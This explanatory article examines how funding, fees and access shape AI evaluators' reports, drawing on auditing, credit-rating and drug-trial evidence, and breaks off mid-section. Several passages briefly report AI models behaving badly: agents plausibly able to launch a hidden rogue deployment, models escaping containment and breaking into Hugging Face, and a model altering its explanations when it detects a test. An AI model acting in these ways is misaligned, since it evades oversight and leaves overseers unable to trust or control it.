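# How funding shapes the findings of AI evaluators, and how to read their reports

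## Who evaluates AI systems and who pays them

An AI evaluator is any person or organization that tests artificial intelligence systems, or the safety procedures of the companies that build them, and reports the results. This includes companies that test their own models. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments, customers and journalists use them to judge what a model can do and how it might fail.

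A result that a developer publishes about its own system is a self-report. A third-party evaluation comes from an organization outside the developer, whoever pays for it. A firm that depends on the developer's fees for its income and a nonprofit that refuses the developer's money both count as third parties.

Evaluators need staff, computing power and AI systems to test. They get these through funding and in-kind support, such as free model use, computing credits, staff time or office space. Either kind of support can create a conflict of interest, which is a financial, personal or political stake that could bias an evaluator's judgement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several stakes besides fees, including shares in the company under test and a later job there. An evaluator with such a stake may still write an accurate report,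 but many readers come to it with a structural prior, an expectation about its verdict based on who funds and controls the evaluator.

### What an evaluation produces

In a typical test, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability in fields such as hacking or biology, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and still others examine a company's safety procedures. The result can be a score, a risk judgement, an incident report or a rating.

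Scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule. OpenAI has an internal benchmark for models that operate a computer. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that the share of misaligned outcomes on this benchmark (roughly, cases of a model doing what its developer did not want) fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Developers usually publish self-reported figures like these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, and often give few details of how they got them.

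In a risk judgement, an evaluator goes further and states how dangerous a situation is. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR judged this plausible by interpreting many tests and documents, and no single measurement establishes it.

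Incident reports reconstruct past events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write a post-mortem, and METR said it took no payment for the work (CNBC, 2026).

A rating condenses many judgements into a grade. *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025) reports that the highest grade the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave in December 2025 was a C-plus, which went to Anthropic and one other company. Another laboratory can check a test score by running the same tasks on the same model, but a letter grade also depends on which criteria the rater chose and how it weighted them.

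### Six positions

AI developers do most testing themselves. Their staff know the models best. In Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox*, Ashootosh Chand of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat calls internal evaluation "reasonable and expected", but sees an inherent tension when one organisation both creates a technology and certifies its safety. Safety teams make up a small share of these companies' staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the data firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff. Three of the companies called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own. The estimate covers everyone in safety work, so probably fewer people run evaluations.

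A developer can also hire outsiders. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards from inside Anthropic. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. On a smaller scale, OpenAI recruits "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave, and offers to pay them. Some decline the payment, and most sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Sherwood News.

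Donations support another group of evaluators, the best known of which is METR. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden also contribute, as do donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. In a report quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms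 with them.

METR's funding has grown fast. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, which CNBC compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises that may run over several years. For example, METR's share of an earlier Audacious Project award was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which is more than all the contributions on its tax filing for the year of the announcement. The increase is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still telling donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

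Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, is funded by donations and paid work. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of all donations with a stated amount. The list of paid and collaborative work includes a wider range of organisations but gives no amounts. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and, in 2026, an audit of its data. Google DeepMind and xAI had models evaluated. Anthropic, the EU AI Office, a British ministry and METR are also on the list. Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a modest financial stake in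 the industry it measures.

The company Vals AI builds tests of practical work in fields such as law, finance and software. It keeps the tasks secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Inc. Russia reports that the model developers pay for the tests, and co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT. Business customers then use the results to choose a model. In August 2026, Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC.

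Government institutes are publicly funded, but in the United States they still need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release; officials said they had renegotiated arrangements from Joe Biden's presidency, according to CGTN (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute both tests models and gives money to METR, another evaluator.

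Advocacy groups mostly judge evidence that others have produced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies and found that only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported serious tests of whether their models could help someone carry out a large-scale biological or cyber attack. Such an index draws much of its material from what companies disclose, so a company cannot prevent a bad grade by refusing access to its models.

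The table gives one example of each position. Its last column is based on who supplies the money and the access, not on published contract terms.

| Position | Example | Income | In-kind support | Who grants access | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | OpenAI's safety testers | OpenAI's budget | Internal computing and staff time | OpenAI's management | OpenAI, by moving or closing the team |
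| Paid contractor | Accenture at Anthropic | Fees from Anthropic | None reported | Anthropic | Anthropic or Accenture |
| Donation-funded nonprofit | METR | Donations; a small EU contract | Free tokens from developers | Each developer | Developers (access and tokens), donors (money), or METR |
| Venture-backed testing firm | Vals AI | Investors; fees from developers | None reported | Developers, for unreleased models | Paying developers or Vals AI; investors can refuse a further round |
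| Government institute | US government testers | Public budget | None reported | Developers, by agreement | Either party to the agreement |
| Advocacy group | Future of Life Institute | Donations | None reported | Nobody, for published documents | Donors; the companies under review cannot |

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to classify evaluations, by who writes the tests: governments, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, or AI companies. It adds that the distinction between developing a test and conducting it can be unclear. For example, Epoch AI built FrontierMath for OpenAI and has also used it to evaluate a Google DeepMind system.

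### From money to a published finding

Evaluating an AI system involves picking a question, getting access to the system, taking measurements, interpreting them and publishing the results. Money or institutional position can influence any of these steps, and sound work at one step does not correct a distortion at another.

What evaluators test depends partly on what the test costs. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to know whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. The choice of test also depends on demand. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained of a "performance-only view of the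 world" in which many evaluations do not measure, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

Access covers the models, internal records and staff that a developer makes available to an evaluator. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. Access also includes time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, had agreed to five business days of testing GPT-6 Astra but got four, NPR reports, although a voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment because of the limited time. Free access to a model can be a favour from the developer, but in Europe it is a regulatory expectation for some models. The code of practice under the AI Act asks developers of models with "systemic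 risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

The two technical choices that matter most in measurement are elicitation and the harness. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability. The harness is the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts in a test. A model with a code interpreter and ten tries may solve a problem that it fails with one try and no tools, so a score means little without a description of the elicitation and the harness. Even a careful score may apply only to the test's specific settings. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside those settings.

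The same test results can support different claims, depending on how someone interprets them. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned system yet, and the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% supports that. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model altered its explanations when it detected a test. A reader who gives most weight to those findings could conclude that Astra is harder to trust.

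The public learns only the results that are published, even when a test is unusually well protected from the developer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini in a sealed computing environment, so that Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's internal parameters. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini was published, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some evaluators' contracts also give the developer a redaction right, which lets it have material removed from a report. Even when outside results are published, they may reach few readers. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that scores from Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis are not the ones people cite most.

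### Why the issue became urgent in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, third-party evaluation was a specialist field. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The Hugging Face break-in then gave METR a public role in explaining a developer's failure. METR had started raising money before the break-in. Its *Updates* dates the $71 million announcement to 14 August and the commitments to the preceding six months.

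In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Within days Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement and said it would pay for the work directly because the work was urgent, though it thinks funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic is also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funding.

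The White House preferred that the industry police itself, which left open who would do the checking. According to Curi, some officials and executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

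Under the Accord, each company works "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The evaluator therefore checks controls that the company designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not name a common auditor or a single method, but agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. CNBC found that questions about funding, access and reporting lines were unanswered.

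In September, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Established assessment firms have an interest in how AI auditing develops. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considered who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, and a note above her article discloses that the firm sells the accredited AI assurance services she discusses.

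## What happens when the inspected company pays the inspector

When a company pays for its own inspection, it usually also decides who gets the next contract. An inspector who reports an unwelcome finding may lose that contract, even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a change. Auditors, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors have worked under this arrangement for decades, and economists have measured how it affects their reports. Commercial testing of advanced AI is much newer, so most of the evidence comes from those older trades and from medical research.

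### When softening a finding pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards and has to decide how plainly to describe it. Let *V* be the future fees that a plain description would cost the evaluator, *p* the chance that someone later exposes a softened report, and *L* the loss the evaluator would suffer from exposure. If the evaluator cares only about money, softening pays when

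*V* > *p* × *L*

An evaluator can soften its findings without lying. It can leave out a failed test, choose a milder word for a risk, or stop looking for problems once the early results are good.

Suppose a testing firm has ten clients, each of which will probably bring in another $2 million. Exposure would drive all of them away, so *L* is $20 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, softening one report has an expected cost of $4 million and protects only $2 million in fees, so the firm does better by being candid. If one developer instead supplied $14 million of the same $20 million, softening a report on that developer would still have an expected cost of $4 million but would protect $14 million. The firm would then do better by being candid only if the chance of exposure were above 70%. In this simple case, where exposure ends the whole business, softening pays whenever the client's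 share of future income is larger than the chance of exposure.

In practice, a developer may keep an evaluator despite a bad report, and if it would do so half the time, *V* is half as large. A firm with many clients has good reason to be strict if the other clients want accurate reports, but if they prefer a lenient inspector, one harsh report can put off several of them. Suppose the firm with ten equal clients loses the one it criticised and half of the other nine. It gives up $11 million, far more than the $4 million expected cost of softening.

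*V* can also include work unrelated to the inspection. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's position at Anthropic raises a similar question. A firm of its size hardly depends on the testing fees, but it also has its arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools, which a dispute over a test could put at risk. This gives Accenture an incentive to soften its findings, but it isn't evidence that Accenture has done so.

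### Evidence from other fields

The most direct test of these incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its auditor. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules over two years for a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the trial, counts 233 plants under the new rules.

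For those plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

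At plants under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. The auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

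Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants improved most. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particle readings falling in the suspicious range just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

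In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. The researchers also estimate that taking proper samples added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so the higher fee alone did not make honest work more profitable.

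The results also show that auditors can misreport without depending on a dominant client. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, so many auditors probably had several small clients. But a reputation for leniency could win work from any plant, so *V* covered much of the market. *p* was low because the regulator rarely did more than a formal review of the reports.

Because the researchers introduced the measures together, nobody can tell from the trial how much central payment would have achieved alone. They argue that it would have achieved little without random assignment, since plants could still have shopped for a favourable auditor. They also argue that without back-checks, a plant could have undermined the higher fee with side payments. The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect, because when it started in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treated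 plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, though, so something else could have contributed.

Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial, even when they try. If they are right, auditors can be biased without intending to be, and changing their incentives might do little to prevent it. In Gujarat, at least, audit reports changed a great deal after the rules changed.

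Credit ratings offer evidence of what happens when only the payer changes. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, S&P's ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which reduced the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

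The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that bonds in general had become safer. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), the journal version of the study, finds that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected rating fees or lower credit quality. S&P had more to gain from issuers expected to pay higher fees, and issuers with lower credit quality had more need of a good rating. This is roughly what one would expect if the size of *V* matters.

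Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers another explanation for the higher ratings, which is that an agency with a contract may learn things about the issuer that outsiders do not know. Bonsall found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies predicted defaults more accurately and in a more timely way relative to investor-paid agencies. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also tended to be more profitable later. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have been right.

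Both explanations can be true. Better information could explain why weak bonds got higher ratings, since their prospects are hard to judge from outside, but it is less clear why it would favour bonds with high fees. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than comparable companies but defaulted no less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, so they apparently trusted the ratings less. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a larger gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

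Charging investors does not guarantee neutrality either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades benefit investors who want high yields, because regulators let them hold less capital against better-rated bonds.

In medicine, the sponsor can have even more control, because it sometimes runs the study itself. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

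Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made a favourable result anywhere from 36% less likely to almost three times as likely.

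The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference in how sponsored and other studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (risk ratio 0.83). A study can therefore look sound on a standard checklist and still favour its sponsor, for example in how it sums up a mixed result.

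This is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat trial, because nobody assigned sponsors to medical studies at random. Companies may sponsor more trials of products they already expect to succeed, and honest trials of better products would give better results. Cochrane still attributes the pattern to an industry bias that standard assessments miss.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators much as the plants in Gujarat did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only agrees to one. There are also far fewer developers than polluting plants. Executives of only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a firm that specialises in testing the most advanced models has few possible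 clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had about 15 to 20 staff. One large contract could easily become the main source of income for an organisation that small.

How likely a softened finding is to be exposed depends on what it claims. Once a developer releases a model, other laboratories can rerun many capability tests and notice if a score is far off. A judgement based on internal records or an unreleased model is much harder to check. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators often rely on private prompts and settings that they do not fully document, and developers sometimes change a model during testing without telling the evaluators. If a second team gets a different result, the first can plausibly blame a change in the model. Even a correct finding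 can go out of date within days or weeks, which makes a softened one easier to excuse.

For a back-check in Gujarat, technicians measured the same pollutants as the auditor had, in the same places and with the same methods. In AI, the closest equivalent would be for a second evaluator to rerun a random sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, with the same tools and access. This is practical for a benchmark score but much less so for a judgement such as METR's that a small rogue deployment was plausible, because two careful teams could disagree on it without either being biased. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to report against. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state their criteria for passing or failing a model. This gives evaluators more room to soften a finding without anyone being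 able to prove it.

An AI developer's interests vary by test, whereas the owner of a polluting plant always wants a low reading. The developer may want a high score on a coding test that it can advertise and a low score on a test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. Payment could therefore push results in opposite directions within one report. The medical review includes studies that companies ran themselves, so its results bear on the evaluations developers report in their own system cards as well as on those by paid contractors.

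The motives of AI evaluators may also limit the effect. Apollo Research, for example, describes its goal as reducing or preventing AI systems that could be catastrophic, and people who join for that reason may accept a loss of income rather than soften a warning. But many evaluators have close social and professional ties to developers' employees, according to research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva cited by Kalkar and colleagues. These ties might make it hard for evaluators to embarrass a former colleague, even if they would never change a finding for money.

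These studies give reason to expect that payment generally matters more when the client controls repeat business and nobody checks the work. The Gujarat trial adds good evidence that the same people will report differently under different rules. But none of the studies justifies discounting the findings of paid AI evaluations by a fixed amount. The 27% figure comes from drug and device research, and the 29% false-reporting rate comes from an audit market with almost no checking.

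### How evaluators and developers handle payment

According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, and no payment depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a mild report, but OpenAI can still choose a different assessor for its next model, so assessors who want repeat business still have an incentive to please it. OpenAI also reviews and approves assessors' reports before publication, which gives it influence that does not depend on money.

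There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's policy. Testing an advanced model takes scarce expertise and a lot of computing power, and many capable groups have no wealthy donors. If only unpaid evaluators could take part, the field would be smaller and more dependent on the few people willing to fund it. Because OpenAI offers payment to every assessor, they don't have to earn it by being friendly, although the company can still decide who gets work and how much.

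Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price, but it sets more conditions than OpenAI states. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from any organisation that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company. The ban on other grants and investments matters because they could be worth more than the evaluation fee and would be harder for a reader to notice.

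The best argument for this policy is that good inspection costs money. In Gujarat, plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors did not take all the measurements. But the low price in Gujarat was the market price, so a market price does not guarantee enough money for the work. For AI, it would be more useful to ask whether the fee covers the staff time and computing the test needs. Apollo Research presents its policy as suitable until the field develops something better, and the policy leaves the developer free to take the next contract elsewhere.

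METR goes further by refusing developers' money, so a developer cannot threaten its income by withholding the next fee. Its rule on donations from developers' employees apparently used to be looser. In an undated appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

Free tokens and access still count towards *V*. If a developer stopped supplying free tokens, METR could pay to use a public model, provided its donors covered the cost. It could not buy access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access, and this applies to unpaid evaluators as much as paid ones.

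Refusing payment can also make it harder for an evaluator to hire skilled staff, and an understaffed evaluator could miss problems that a well-paid contractor would find. METR competes with developers for researchers, and it told donors that fundraising limited its hiring at a time when pay at AI companies was rising rapidly. Its recent fundraising probably eases this constraint, but few other evaluators can expect to raise as much. METR's policy protects better against pressure from developers, but Apollo's is easier for a new organisation to copy.

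### Proposed remedies

A reform can reduce *V*, raise *p* or raise *L*. Heavier penalties will not always be enough. For the firm that gets $14 million of its expected $20 million from one developer, with a 20% chance of exposure, a penalty would have to exceed $70 million to make candour the better choice, and the firm does not have that much to lose. Someone would have to raise the chance of exposure or take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

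Brundage and colleagues propose a combination of measures. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait for a set period first. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation would raise *L*, and regular inspections of auditors' work would raise *p*.

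They warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may end up "rubber stamping" the developers' claims, and they list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding. They are particularly interested in insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a risk may have to pay for it. But they find little evidence on how well the alternatives work, so they recommend research rather than any one payment model. The bond evidence supports that caution, since an agency paid by investors had its own bias.

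Many people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could benefit from it. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is at AVERI, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the AI Underwriting Company. More auditing would mean more work or influence for evaluators, and a larger role for insurers could help a company that sells insurance. The paper states, however, that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The organisations share an interest in a bigger auditing field, but their income comes from different sources, and strict payment rules would cost some of them money.

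AEF-1 is a voluntary attempt to set common rules. It is the first statement on standards from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that started in December 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, AVERI, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and Transluce, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI models. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators now almost always negotiate separate, confidential contracts with developers. An evaluator who objects to a term may lose the work to one who accepts it. If all serious evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer would have fewer lenient alternatives, and *V* would fall.

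Kalkar and colleagues recommend guidance by Conrad Stosz, who works at Transluce, and others. Under this guidance, people should take no part in evaluating a developer if they or their close family directly own shares in it. The rule addresses a personal stake that would remain even if the evaluator's contract changed. However, the forum has no legal power, and a developer can still hire a firm that ignores its standards. Evaluators also wrote these rules themselves, so readers may want to check whether the rules mainly restrict developers or restrict evaluators as well.

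Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers pay into a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million per large company. Assessors would also rotate so that none works with the same developer for too long. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a rotation rule, so the fund's power to choose the assessor would probably matter more than rotation.

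If nearly all of an evaluator's income came from a common fund, the fund would itself be a dominant client, and the evaluator would have every reason to please whoever ran it. This would be useful if the managers rewarded accuracy, and harmful if they preferred evaluators to keep quiet about problems. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the first money. They want an independent organisation to run the fund, with input from civil society. A voluntary fund would still depend on companies that could stop contributing.

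Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory. In their plan, one public or nonprofit body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the fees, assigns the evaluators and pays them. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern the administrator. The administrator also keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator can block. This plan would come closest to the combination used in Gujarat, because it includes central payment, outside assignment and a version of back-checks.

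Some companies already pay for reviews without choosing the reviewer. Drug companies pay fees that fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration, but the agency makes the decision. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside reviewer for a financial firm and make the firm pay. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts, shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta for further money. Kalkar and colleagues have interests of their own. Their affiliations include Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, two AI evaluation businesses, and their proposal to extend independent checks to companies that merely use AI would create a much larger market.

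State laws have so far done more to identify evaluators than to change who pays them. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and its companion, SB 813, lets organisations apply for official recognition based on their expertise, independence and documented methods. SB 813 does not require developers to be evaluated. A public register could make it easier to follow an auditor's record across clients, and losing official recognition would hurt a firm that had relied on it. Neither measure by itself stops developers from choosing their own auditors.

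Legal rewards for a good result could increase the pressure on evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has created a pilot programme that lets companies use a passed verification to support their case in civil lawsuits. This makes favourable findings, and evaluators likely to give them, more valuable to companies. Fazeli argues similarly that when bond regulation depends on ratings, it creates an incentive for high ratings, whoever pays the rating agency.

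Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, covering how they assess catastrophic risks. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not name a body to approve them. A strict reading of "financially independent" would exclude any auditor paid by the developer and would push Illinois towards some form of pooled payment. A looser reading could allow the fee and exclude only other ties, such as shares or consulting contracts. In that case, if developers chose their own auditors, the law would guarantee a new contract every year for any auditor the developer wanted to keep, which would raise *V*.

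## How donors influence which questions are studied and who studies them

Evaluators that refuse developers' money usually depend on donors instead. Donors can affect what the public learns about AI even if they never see a draft report or ask for a change, because their donations determine which groups can hire staff and keep working.

Funding can bias which questions researchers study or what answers they reach. Suppose donors pay for fifty tests of whether models can help someone build a biological weapon, and for none of whether models treat job applicants unfairly. If the second question matters as much as the first, the research agenda is biased, but that is no reason to doubt any of the fifty results. The results would be biased if all fifty teams used a method that exaggerates what models can do.

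A second team with a better method can expose a biased answer, but repeating the fifty tests would never reveal that nobody had looked at job applicants. In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott similarly distinguish choices of method within individual studies from processes that shape a whole research community's agenda. One of those processes, industrial selection, can also bias a field's answers even when every researcher in it is honest.

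### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) developed the idea from a medical disaster. In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and many hoped that suppressing it with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed this approach but warned that the drugs could themselves be dangerous. His group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to establish. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

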